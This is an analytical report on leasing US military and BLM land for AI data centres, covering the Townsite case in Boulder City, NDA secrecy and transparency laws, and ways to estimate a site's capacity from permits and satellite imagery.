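The statute normally limits these leases to less than five years, but the defense secretary can allow a longer one in the public interest, according to Perkins Coie's *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025). Data centres depend on this exception, since few lenders would finance a gigawatt campus on land the tenant might lose after five years. The Air Force has offered 50-year terms, and the Army's first two projects have terms of the same length, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

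The Army prefers rent in kind, such as new infrastructure on the base, electricity or computing power, while the Air Force asked for cash when it offered land in Alaska, according to CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission*. Computing power is awkward as rent because the two sides have to agree what it is worth, and its price could change enormously over 50 years. Cash rent is a risk for investors because the government may reset it to market value during the lease, which would cut into their returns.

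Most of the computing would probably serve private customers. The Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any military use of data centres on its land. If the developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force wants the first right to buy power during a grid outage. The Pentagon can also end a lease if the tenant breaks its terms, according to ClearanceJobs (2026).

A conditional selection comes well before any of this takes effect. It does not commit the government to lease the land or the company to build on it, and it leaves the rent, power supply and environmental review unsettled. It is weaker than an option on private land, because a company in exclusive negotiations has no agreed price and no right to the land, and so does not yet have site control.

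### Fort Bliss and Dugway

In February 2026 the Army sought proposals for commercial data centres at four bases: Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. On 26 March it announced conditional selections for two of them (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). The investment firm Carlyle would negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, beside El Paso. CyrusOne, a data centre operator owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would negotiate for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army said that "the deal is not yet final".

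The announced capacity is 2.5 to 3 GW at Fort Bliss and 1 GW at Dugway, according to Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*. The Army would be entitled to a percentage of the capacity at each site. These figures are hard to reconcile with the investment of about $2 billion per project reported in 李's *以土地换算力*, which draws on the Financial Times. At Vantage's cost per megawatt for Shackelford, which excludes the computers, $2 billion would pay for about 110 MW of IT power. The investment figure may cover only a first phase, in which case most of the announced capacity has no reported funding.

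The power supply at Fort Bliss was also undecided. In April, El Paso Electric said Army officials had projected a demand of 3 GW but were still reviewing the power source and whether to connect to the regional grid (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The Army had not formally asked the utility for service. El Paso Water said it had only recently joined the discussions. Bisnow reported that the campus would generate its own power and use a closed water system. This would reduce its dependence on both utilities, but the campus would probably need a large power plant with its own air permit.

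Without confirmation from the Army or Carlyle, it is unclear whether Carlyle has signed a lease. On 21 May Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army about the "proposed" lease and residents' concerns over its location, security and environmental effects. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published by In These Times in December, reported that the Army had leased the land to Carlyle. It cited a Military.com reporter who counted two of the military's data centre projects as real deals. That could refer to the two selections in March, which were agreements to negotiate. The article also said the administration "plans to build" the Fort Bliss data centre, which suggests that major construction had not begun. At Dugway, the last confirmed step is the conditional selection.

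The Army expects "initial operating capability" at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, and at Dugway in fiscal 2029. The Fort Bliss date looks very tight, because at Abilene's pace a site cleared in December 2026 would not open until March 2028. A small first phase could open sooner and might let the Army say it had met its target, even with nearly all of the 3 GW still to come.

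### The Air Force's offers

The Air Force started earlier than the Army but has made less progress. On 15 October 2025 it offered over 3,100 acres at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. About 2,000 of those acres are at Edwards, in the Mojave Desert, with high-voltage equipment just outside the fence.

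Bidders had to plan for at least 100 MW, though they could build it in phases. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*, they had to obtain all their power and water at their own cost and show how they would protect supplies for the base and its neighbours. Being near transmission lines therefore did not guarantee that a bidder could get power from them. The Air Force also offered to move a base's fence where possible, so that construction workers and technicians would not have to go through military security every day. It expected to choose companies in January 2026, but it is unclear whether it did.

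In April 2026 the Air Force offered another 12 parcels, totalling 4,700 acres, at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station in Alaska. Cold air makes cooling easier there, but Alaska's grid does not connect to other states' grids, so a gigawatt campus would probably have to generate its own power. The Air Force told bidders not to include government purchases of computing or power in their plans, so they would have to find commercial tenants willing to put their computers in Alaska. It later extended the deadline for proposals from 29 May to 29 June.

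Li's article (李) covered both Air Force offers and the Army's plans for Fort Hood and Fort Bragg. Li reported that most of these projects were still out for bids or under evaluation, with no formal contracts.

### The Army's request for power plants

On 19 November 2026 the Army issued a new request, this time giving priority to electricity. It would prefer a power plant with a data centre beside it, will consider a power plant alone, and will reject a data centre alone, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

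Leasing land for a data centre could help the Army protect a base from long power outages. A base that depends on the public grid is vulnerable to them, and a data centre's owner may be willing to pay for a power plant far larger than the base could justify. But during a long outage, the base and the data centre would both need the plant's electricity, so the lease would have to settle who gets it first.

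The request covers nine bases. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg are on the list again, which suggests that the February offer had not produced a lease covering all the available land there. The other seven are Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Tooele Army Depot in Utah and Sierra Army Depot in California. The leases would last 25 years and could be extended.

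| Offer | Land | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Over 3,100 acres at five bases | Selections expected in January 2026, outcome unclear |
| Army, February 2026 | Fort Bliss, Dugway, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg | Conditional selections at Fort Bliss and Dugway, with an unconfirmed report of a lease at Fort Bliss |
| Air Force, April 2026 | 4,700 acres at three installations in Alaska | Proposals were due on 29 June, outcome unclear |
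| Army, November 2026 | Nine bases | Proposals due on 18 January 2027 |

### How a right of way on public land works

On Bureau of Land Management (BLM) land, the company usually chooses the site and applies for it, so there may be no competition. The company describes the project in its application and pays BLM's processing costs. BLM checks the proposal against its land-use plan for the area, consults other governments and carries out a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The agency can refuse the application if the project conflicts with the plan or is not in the public interest.

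If BLM approves, it issues a grant that sets out what the company may build, where and for how long. The company normally pays rent and a monitoring fee, according to EconoTimes' *Group Counts 35 Data Center Cases on U.S. Public Land* (2026). BLM can waive the rent in some cases. The land stays in public ownership, and the company needs BLM's permission to substantially change the project's location or use.

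The company requests such a change by applying to amend the grant. BLM's regulations generally set the same requirements for a substantial amendment as for a new application. But BLM can rely on an earlier environmental review if the new project is similar enough to the one already studied. An amendment can then be much faster than a new application, and BLM approved the first data centre on its land this way.

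### How Townsite's solar farm became a data centre

In 2023 BLM granted Townsite Solar 2 LLC a right of way for a solar farm with battery storage near Boulder City, Nevada, about 26 miles southeast of Las Vegas. The company belongs to a joint venture between Skylar, energy trader Bill Perkins's Houston investment firm, and the renewable energy company Arevon. Arevon told Heatmap that it was a passive partner with a stake of less than 25% (*How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center*), so Skylar appears to control the project.

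After Trump's July 2025 order on data centres, the company applied to change the grant. BLM approved the amendment on 26 June 2026, allowing a data centre on the same 88.5 acres, with four buildings totalling 300,000 square feet and a demand of 167 MW. That demand is small compared with that of the largest AI campuses, but more than three times Boulder City's peak. The developer planned to buy electricity on the open market and use diesel or gas generators for backup. A closed-loop cooling system would comply with the regional water authority's ban on evaporative cooling.

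To justify reusing the solar farm's environmental assessment, BLM argued that the two projects would occupy the same land, take about the same time to build and stay below 30 feet. It also described both as industrial uses that were "predominantly electrical and solid state in nature". These similarities reveal little about the effects that matter most, such as those of the data centre's power demand and backup generators.

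Nada Culver, BLM's second-ranking official under Biden, told Heatmap that the agency had departed from its usual practice. The main law governing BLM land requires the agency to coordinate its planning with local governments, and Boulder City said it had no advance notice of the decision.

### What Boulder City had decided

The developer had also proposed the data centre on 88.5 acres of city-owned land next to the federal parcel. In May 2026 the planning commission voted 6–1 against the proposal, but the city council had not yet decided (Boulder City Review, *Boulder City Planning Commission rejects plan for data center*). The council's decision was still pending in June (Las Vegas Weekly, *Boulder City residents rally against data center*). The developer then withdrew its application, so the council appears never to have voted on it. Heatmap overstated the outcome when it reported that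 the city's government had rejected the proposal, as did KTNV's *Boulder City Planning Commission rejects AI data center proposal* when it reported that the rejection stopped the project.

Sources also disagree about when the developer turned to BLM. KTNV's *Interior Department pauses BLM's plans for proposed Boulder City data center* reports that the developer went to BLM after withdrawing from the city process. But a city spokeswoman told Meadows (2026) that the developer was seeking federal approval while the city was still considering its proposal (*Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers*). The dates support the city's account, since Las Vegas Weekly was already reporting in June that federal land was the developer's fallback if the council refused, and BLM approved the amendment before the end of that month.

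The city learned of the approval in early July. It says the federal parcel is within its jurisdiction, so the data centre would rely on city emergency services. Officials also expect the city to pay for water and sewer connections and road maintenance. The city would have received an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes if the developer had built on city land. That is a small sum for the developer, since the data centre would earn $1.7 billion to $2 billion a year, based on Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt. Avoiding the council vote probably mattered far more to the developer than saving on payments to the city.

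Townsite Solar 2 said it wanted Boulder City to receive as much revenue as possible wherever the data centre was built. That promise is weaker than a city lease, which would have let the city set and enforce terms.

### The order that stopped Townsite

The city and the environmental groups appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a tribunal within BLM's parent department. On 1 September 2026 Judge David Gunter granted a stay, which bars construction while the appeals continue. The board found that the environmental groups were likely to show that BLM had acted unlawfully, according to *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of those groups.

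According to the Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*, Gunter wrote that the solar farm and the data centre were "fundamentally dissimilar" and that BLM had never analysed the environmental harms of a data centre in any document. The second finding could affect other developers who want to convert solar grants, because they will find it hard to avoid a new study if no earlier BLM review covers a data centre's effects.

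The developer had warned that a stay would damage the project's reputation in the market and pressure the company to abandon it. Gunter gave more weight to the likely permanent harm to people who use the land and to the city's potential loss of revenue. He accepted that building data centres was important to the country, but neither BLM nor the developer had shown that this one was particularly important to that effort, according to The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026).

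BLM could still revive the project, because the stay is not a final ruling. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told Boulder City Review that the agency could expand its environmental assessment, take public comments and then approve the data centre despite local opposition. That would fix the procedural fault the board identified. The developer has said it will conduct a comprehensive environmental review.

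Even with a new approval, the project could face higher costs. Nevada's governor said the developer could not transfer a state tax break for the solar farm to the data centre. State legislators are also drafting a bill to consider pausing data centres across Nevada and rolling back their tax breaks. On 2 December the project was still in dispute, according to LEX 18's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

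### The other applications

In September 2026 the Washington Sun reported, based on public records, at least 12 proposals for data centres covering 17,600 acres of public land in six states. At Shackelford's density, that much land could hold around 20 GW of IT power, more than all the sites in Epoch AI's database combined. However, these proposals are only requests for land.

A later count found more cases. The Center for Western Priorities, the conservation group that published Groetzinger's criticism of the Townsite approval, searched BLM's land records and counted 35 active cases on 16 October. They were in Arizona, Idaho, Nevada, Oregon, Utah and Wyoming. EconoTimes gave this breakdown:

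| What the company wants to build | Active cases |
|---|---|
| Apparent data centre campus | 17 |
| Apparent supporting works, such as roads, water pipelines and power lines | 13 |
| Unclear | 5 |

The 17 campus cases may be consistent with the Washington Sun's figure of at least 12 proposals, because some of the locations overlap and several cases may belong to one campus. Some of the supporting works could serve campuses on private land rather than public land.

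Of the 35 cases, 29 were pending, three were authorised and three had interim status. The cases include both campuses and supporting works, so BLM had not necessarily approved three data centres. Townsite is the only widely known data centre approval, and its developer cannot currently build.

The group's total of more than 24,000 acres is less reliable than its count of cases. More than 9,000 of those acres come from an estimate for one proposal, Project Beehive, for which BLM recorded no acreage. The total also includes the full area of every case, so the same land can be counted twice. But the group may have missed applications, because BLM has no separate category for data centres and a case may have an unfamiliar name.

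In August a BLM spokesperson told Meadows that the agency had no applications for data centres on its land in Wyoming, yet the October count included the state. The Wyoming cases may be for supporting works rather than campuses, or companies may have filed them after August.

Rob Wallace, a former assistant interior secretary, told Meadows that developers in Wyoming would be unwise to use a fast federal process to override state and local objections. A data centre on public land still needs roads, water and fire protection, which local governments often provide. Townsite's developer avoided a vote in Boulder City, but then faced the city in an appeal that stopped the project before construction began.

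## What is kept confidential and what must be disclosed

Boulder City found out about the Townsite data centre after federal officials had approved it. People who live near private sites often find out late too, usually because local officials have promised the developer not to discuss the project. Public records eventually reveal a good deal about most projects, but they are spread across many offices, and some appear only after officials have made the main decisions.

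### How a project stays hidden

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone promises not to reveal certain information. Developers often ask mayors, legislators and economic development officials to sign one before sharing their plans.

In Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, NDAs covered a data centre project for well over a year. The developer, Applied Digital, signed some with the state's economic development agency in December 2024 and others with the local board negotiating the deal in January 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The board approved the deal with little discussion at a public meeting on 23 April, and the state announced it in May. Residents questioned the company at a town hall in June, after the deal was done. Officials told them an environmental study had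 found negligible effects, but said they would not release the study.

Confidentiality agreements are common in data centre projects. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a research partner found them in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia projects they surveyed. Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported that such agreements covered four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials knew about a project more than a year before the public did. These counts could be too low because researchers can miss undisclosed agreements.

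Louisiana's nondisclosure agreements are unusually broad. Reporters there found that elected officials had signed at least 54 since early 2024, for data centres and other projects. No elected official signed one with the state agency during the previous governor's last four years in office, according to The Lens' *‘A muzzle on elected officials’* (2026). Some legislators signed agreements with no end date that cover any project the agency discusses with them, and many of these legislators sit on committees that consider laws affecting such projects. Companies can add their own terms. Meta made everyone in the talks over Hyperion sign its own agreement first.

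Officials and companies also use code names to refer to a project without naming the company. When a project's name changes, it is harder to connect new records with old ones. The Boyce agreements used "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel" for the project now called Delta Forge 1. A 716-acre project south of Cheyenne, Wyoming, was first called Project Jade and then Project Tembo. By August 2026, Meadows had reported that Google was behind it.

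Companies can use subsidiaries to keep their names out of deeds and permits. Acoma LLC applied for Project Jupiter's air permits in November 2025, and Yucca Growth Infrastructure later became the applicant. Someone searching the state's files for Oracle or OpenAI could have missed both applicants. Developers do the same on federal land. Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC leased the Energy Department's 189 acres at Portsmouth, and Townsite's developer kept the name of its solar farm.

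Utilities often keep the terms of their supply contracts secret. On 31 October 2025, DTE asked Michigan regulators to approve its contracts for the Saline Township campus without a full hearing, and it blacked out large parts of the public versions. The regulators approved the contracts that December, with conditions. The hidden terms can affect other customers, because a supply contract helps determine who pays for new power plants if the data centre closes early.

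Permit applicants can also withhold trade secrets. Acoma did this at Project Jupiter, where the New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained in 2025 about the extent of the redactions. But the federal Clean Air Act does not let companies treat emissions data as a trade secret, so the public could still see that the limit requested for each of Jupiter's gas plants was just below the 250-ton threshold.

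### The arguments for and against secrecy

Secrecy helps developers keep land prices down, but it largely stops serving that purpose once they hold options on all the parcels they need. In many places, they still have to win a rezoning vote after that.

Officials defend confidentiality mainly by citing competition between states. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, told reporters that a company considering several states does not want each to know what the others have offered. It may also want to hide its interest in a region from rivals. She said NDAs let her agency bring more officials into the talks, and that without them "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen".

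Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group critical of corporate power, replies that officials negotiate worse when they cannot compare offers. He traces the aggressive use of NDAs to Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters, in which some bids reached billions of dollars. Bourgeois and Garofalo could both be right, because a state that refuses NDAs on its own might lose projects to its neighbours, but states might pay less overall if none of them signed.

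Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gave securities law as his company's main reason for using NDAs. News of a new campus can move a listed company's share price, and an NDA protects officials who might otherwise break insider trading rules without realising it. But those rules restrict trading on secret information and do not stop a company from announcing its plans earlier. Cummins also said he would like to stop using NDAs "because it just feels sneaky to people".

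Security is a good reason to withhold floor plans, guard arrangements and the exact routes of cables. It is a weaker reason to withhold a site's total power demand, water supply or tax breaks, because this information would be of little use to an attacker.

West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is the best evidence that large projects can proceed without NDAs. A $10 billion data centre is under construction there, and the parish president, Kenny Havard, chose not to sign any. The parish posted its water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the final contract on its website. Havard accepts that an NDA may make sense for proprietary information, but not for land sales or tax incentives. Other companies might not accept these terms. Some local governments have been willing to lose a project over secrecy. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion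 data centre without knowing which company was behind it, according to the AI Now Institute.

Bourgeois also argued that communities opposed to data centres should zone against them in advance. Bruce Hamilton, who runs a free-speech law clinic at Tulane University, answered that communities cannot write rules for every industry before it arrives. Secrecy also undermines her argument, because residents have little reason to demand new zoning when they don't know a developer is interested.

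### What becomes public on private land

No single public database lists every data centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Anyone investigating a private site has to combine records like these:

| Record | Who holds it | When it usually appears | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning agenda and site plan | City or county | Days or weeks before a hearing | Location, size and applicant |
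| Deed and parcel record | County recorder or assessor | After the sale | Legal name of the buyer, acreage and sometimes the price |
| Air permit application | State or local air regulator | After filing, or when the comment period opens | Generators, emissions, address and often the building plans |
| Building permit | Local or state officials | Around the start of construction | Size, cost and expected dates for each building |
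| Tax agreement | The government granting it | Around the time of the vote | Promised investment and the size of the tax break |
| Utility commission docket | State utility commission | When the utility seeks approval | New power plants and lines, and sometimes the site's demand |
| Securities filing | Securities and Exchange Commission | Within four business days for many major contracts, otherwise quarterly or yearly | Leases, guarantees, debts and risks |

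Deeds are reliable, but they often appear late in the process. A developer may hold an option for a year or more without recording it, so the county's files can still list a farmer as the owner while the company negotiates for power. Air permits are often the most useful record, because nearly every large data centre has diesel backup generators that require a permit. Researchers can use the number and size of the generators to help estimate a site's power demand.

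UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the records behind one public tracker, including air permits, county land-use cases, parcel maps and the Environmental Protection Agency's register of regulated facilities. Much of the tracker's American permit data comes from California and Virginia. Coverage elsewhere depends partly on whether officials put their files online, and Epoch AI warns that some sites have no permits online.

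Even where NDAs are widely used, some public review remains. In Louisiana, major air permits require a public comment period, and an elected commission must approve the power agreement for a very large project. However, the commission voted 4–1 in December 2025 to speed up its approval of power plants for such projects. Residents who first hear of a data centre when the company announces it may therefore have less time to study the plans.

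Companies can be more candid in securities filings than in public announcements, because they can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Six months after the Portsmouth groundbreaking, SB Energy disclosed in a securities filing that the gas plants lacked financing. A developer with no publicly traded shares or bonds may never have to file anything comparable.

### What becomes public on federal land

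| Record | Who publishes it | When it usually appears | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | The agency offering the land | Before it chooses a company | Parcels, acreage, conditions and sometimes a draft lease |
| NEPA documents | The agency reviewing the project | Before or after the decision, depending on the review | Project description, expected effects and the agency's reasoning |
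| Land records and plan of development | Bureau of Land Management (BLM) | After a company applies | Applicant, location, acreage and intended use |
| FAST-41 dashboard | Permitting Council | Within 14 days of an accepted notice | Federal permits, deadlines and delays |
| Documents under the Freedom of Information Act | Any federal agency | On request, often after months | Leases, emails and calendars, with exempt parts removed |

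A solicitation can alert the public to a site before any company has a claim to it. In April 2025 the Department of Energy named its 16 candidate sites in a request for information, 15 months before it announced a developer for Paducah. Private buyers rarely give neighbours that much warning. When the department picked four of the sites in July 2025, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* said further details would follow in a separate solicitation for each.

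The NEPA register is less dependable. At Portsmouth, the department's first form left out the purpose of the lease, and the form that mentioned data centres appeared five months later. A BLM plan of development, in which the applicant describes what it wants to build, can be more informative. Our Public Lands and Waters' *Bureau of Land Management Approves First-Ever AI Data Center on Public Lands* reproduced maps from Townsite's plan showing where the project is relative to Boulder City and Lake Mead.

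Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask for an agency's records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, though many requests take far longer. Agencies can withhold confidential business information, and a 2019 Supreme Court ruling made this easier by dropping the requirement to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The law covers only records that the government holds, so nobody can use a request to obtain a tenant's contract with an AI company if the tenant never gave it to an agency.

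### What neither route reveals

Developers do not have to disclose who uses the computers, whether they build on federal or private land. Deeds, leases and permits name the owner, the applicant or the operator of the generators, and any of these may be a subsidiary. Epoch AI notes that when AI companies rent computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, the deals for particular sites are often secret. Even when the user is known, its share of a site's capacity may be unknown.

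Ordinary permits don't require developers to disclose how many AI chips a building will hold. Satellite images can't show this either, because the chips are indoors. In its report, the Federation of American Scientists cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of the chips are all hard to determine from above. The federation defends using satellite images to check construction and roughly estimate capacity, but agrees that they cannot show the chips.

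Actual electricity use is also usually private, with meter readings available only to the utility and its customer. A permit or a utility filing may show the most a site could draw, but data centres rarely run at their limit, so that figure does not show how much electricity the site used in a given year.

Companies sometimes volunteer details about their data centres. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the number of chips and the power capacity at Abilene, Elon Musk has posted about the two Colossus sites, and OpenAI has announced its leases at Portsmouth. But companies choose when to volunteer a number and need not correct it when their plans change.

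### Whether federal land is more open in practice

When a federal agency offers land through a competition, the public can learn more about it than about private land, at least until the agency chooses a company. The Energy Department, the Army and the Air Force all published their parcels and conditions in advance. Agencies disclose less after the choice. The results of the Air Force's offers and of the Fort Bliss negotiations, for example, are still unclear. When a county votes on rezoning private land, it must do so at a public meeting, so residents at least know the result.

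BLM's process is harder to follow because the agency usually doesn't issue a solicitation. Applications are public in principle, but BLM has no separate category for data centres, so the Washington Sun and the Center for Western Priorities each had to compile its own list from the records. A resident who doesn't know the applicant's name or the location could easily miss a nearby project. People who know where to look can still find some projects early. Patrick Donnelly of the Center for Biological Diversity told Heatmap that BLM's online materials showed at least two more data centres, both with their own gas power, about to begin federal permitting.

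In Boulder City, the same developer proposed a data centre on neighbouring city and federal parcels, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The proposal for the city parcel went through hearings and a recorded planning vote, and the developer published an economic report that forecast $5.1 million a year in property tax. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved the federal parcel with no new hearing or comment period. When Heatmap asked for comment, a BLM spokesperson sent the text of the agency's press release. BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026) said the project supported federal efforts to speed up permits for data centres.

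Other federal records don't establish how the developer won approval. Lobbying disclosures show that Arevon, a partner in the project, hired former interior secretary David Bernhardt's firm around the time the federal process began. Arevon said it had not directly hired lobbyists for the data centre, and Bernhardt's firm said it had no involvement in the project.

The public also learns late, if at all, about Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's meetings. *How energy execs jockeyed for Burgum's attention* (Bravender, 2026) uses internal records to show that energy executives competed for time with him in the first months of the administration. It was published in March 2026, about a year after those requests. Seeking a meeting is ordinary lobbying and does not prove that any company received land as a result. But a company that can discuss federal land privately with the secretary has an advantage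 over a town that learns of a project only after its approval.

### New limits on non-disclosure agreements

Legislators in more than a dozen states have tried to stop officials from signing NDAs about data centres. By 21 August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed such a measure, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. The main measures are these:

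| Measure | What it requires or allows | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware SB 312 | Bars state and local NDAs that hide data centres of 100 MW or more | Passed both chambers in June 2026, governor's signature unconfirmed |
| Pennsylvania Executive Order 2026-05 | Bars NDAs by agencies under the governor and requires yearly energy and water reports | Signed on 18 August 2026 |
| Pennsylvania Senate bill | Would bar NDAs with both state and local governments | Approved by a Senate committee by 1 October 2026 |
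| New Jersey S-4304 | Would bar NDAs that keep proposed data centres out of public review | Passed the Senate in October 2026 |
| Florida SB 484 | Lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year | Signed on 7 May 2026 |
| Minnesota HF 4077 | Would have barred NDAs by municipalities | Rejected by a House committee in April 2026 |
| North Dakota bill | Would have barred NDAs for data centres and other industrial projects | Rejected in September 2026 |

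Delaware's bill would make officials' nondisclosure agreements "void and unenforceable", WBOC reported, so an official who had signed one could still speak. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) applies the ban to any site capable of using 100 MW, even if it uses less. The bill passed the Senate 20–0 and the House 37–3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026).

Business groups have had more success elsewhere. Florida legislators removed an NDA ban from their bill under pressure from the business lobby, according to the Miami Herald. The governor had wanted more openness, but the version he signed let companies make secret agreements with state agencies, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). Minnesota's bill passed one House committee without opposition, but Republicans on another rejected it after hearing from two business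 groups, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*. In North Dakota, the governor and industry representatives testified against a ban (Beach (2026), *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). Carmenaty (2026), in *ND lawmakers reject ban on data center non-disclosure agreements*, reported its defeat three days later.

A Wisconsin bill would ban NDAs while protecting trade secrets, which addresses part of the companies' argument for them. Some lawyers expect more bans. Husch Blackwell's *The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State* advises developers to review their use of NDAs before the law forces them to.

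Pennsylvania's order applies to data centres with a peak demand above 25 MW (MeriTalk, 2026), so it covers many more sites than Delaware's bill would. But its NDA ban applies only to agencies under the governor's control (Spotlight PA, 2026). Townships, which make many of the zoning decisions, can still sign NDAs. The Senate bill would also ban township NDAs, according to *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*.

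The order also created a public map of every proposed data centre that has approached the state's environmental regulator, showing the status of its permits. According to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), public databases listed over 100 projects in the state, but only 58 had discussed permits with the regulator, 15 had applied for at least one, and five had all the permits for their first phase. A resident who saw only the announcements would have greatly overestimated how many projects were ready to build.

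### Energy and water reporting

Pennsylvania's order requires the most disclosure of actual use. Operators must give the environmental regulator their total electricity, gas and water consumption for the previous year, their average hourly energy use at peak times and their highest daily water demand. The permit map is already online, but the governor's announcement did not say whether each site's consumption would also be made public.

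Virginia taxes data centres' electricity use, according to McGuireWoods (2026). To collect the tax, the state will need to know how much they use, but tax returns are normally confidential. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data centre bills in September 2026 after vetoing earlier ones. The signed bills mainly aim to make the industry pay its own costs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers as voters turn against* (2026).

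Federal reporting is at an earlier stage. The Clean Cloud Act, a Senate bill introduced in April 2025, would require the government to collect annual figures on data centres' electricity use, but Congress has not passed it. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, began pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia in 2026 and says it plans a mandatory national survey. It publishes the results of its existing commercial building surveys as totals by region and building type. If it does the same with the new survey, the results will help utilities forecast demand, but residents still won't be able to look up how much power a particular campus uses.

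## Estimating a site's capacity from permits and satellite images

Outsiders can rarely read a data centre's electricity meter, so they estimate its capacity from the equipment around it. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and most large AI sites remove that heat with outdoor equipment that satellites can photograph. Air permits list the backup generators, and in a few cases a company discloses how many chips a building holds. Each kind of evidence gives a separate estimate, and analysts can be more confident when several agree.

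### Finding and identifying a site

Investigators usually start with a lead, and Epoch AI finds most candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. Closer images showed buildings that matched an Amazon data centre Epoch AI had already identified in Indiana. Epoch AI also came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio.

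What an analyst can see depends on how much ground each pixel covers:

| Size of one pixel | Typical source | What is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose images are free | Land clearing, building outlines and roofs |
| 50 cm or finer | Commercial satellites, with some older images free on Google Earth | Computer halls, generators, substations and large cooling towers |
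| 30 cm or finer | The sharpest commercial satellite and aerial images | Individual fans on a chiller |

Sentinel-2 photographs the same place every few days, so an analyst can use its free images to date the start of land clearing. They are too coarse to show a generator, but the analyst can buy a sharper image once there is equipment to count. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a single recent high-resolution image can cost thousands.

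A large flat-roofed building could also be a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for three features that together suggest an AI data centre:

- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. In some images the fans look like dark holes.
- **Backup generators.** These are plain rectangular boxes in a row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
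- **A substation.** In the United States this usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In some other countries a building covers it.

A hall surrounded only by trucks and loading docks is probably a warehouse. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. A nearby substation can be misleading because it may serve the neighbours instead of the data centre.

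The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centres from satellite images alone, because many of the buildings look too generic. The Madison County search succeeded partly because Epoch AI already knew the county and what Amazon's buildings look like. When an image search fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search text sources, and a permit often gives the address.

### Counting backup generators

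The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers from an air permit:

backup capacity = number of generators × rating of each generator

For example, an application to the Wisconsin DNR, the state's environmental regulator, lists 39 main generators rated at 3 MW each, which together could supply 117 MW. It also lists a smaller generator for administration and two fire pumps, which an analyst should leave out because they do not back up the computers.

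The result usually overstates what the data centre needs, because operators install spare generators in case some fail to start. Planning documents for three Californian projects show the size of the overstatement, because they give both the generators and a limit or a maximum demand. In the state's online register of environmental reviews, CEQAnet's *SCH Number 2023020228* covers the Bower data centre and CEQAnet's *SCH Number 2021080438* covers one called CA3. The City of Gilroy's *AWS GDC Project Description and Figures* covers the third, an Amazon building.

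| Project | Main generators | Number × rating | Limit or maximum demand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bower | 32 of 3 MW | 96 MW | 72 MW | 1.33 |
| CA3 | 44 of 2.75 MW | 121 MW | 96 MW | 1.26 |
| Amazon, Gilroy, first building | 25 of 2.5 MW | 62.5 MW | 49 MW | 1.28 |

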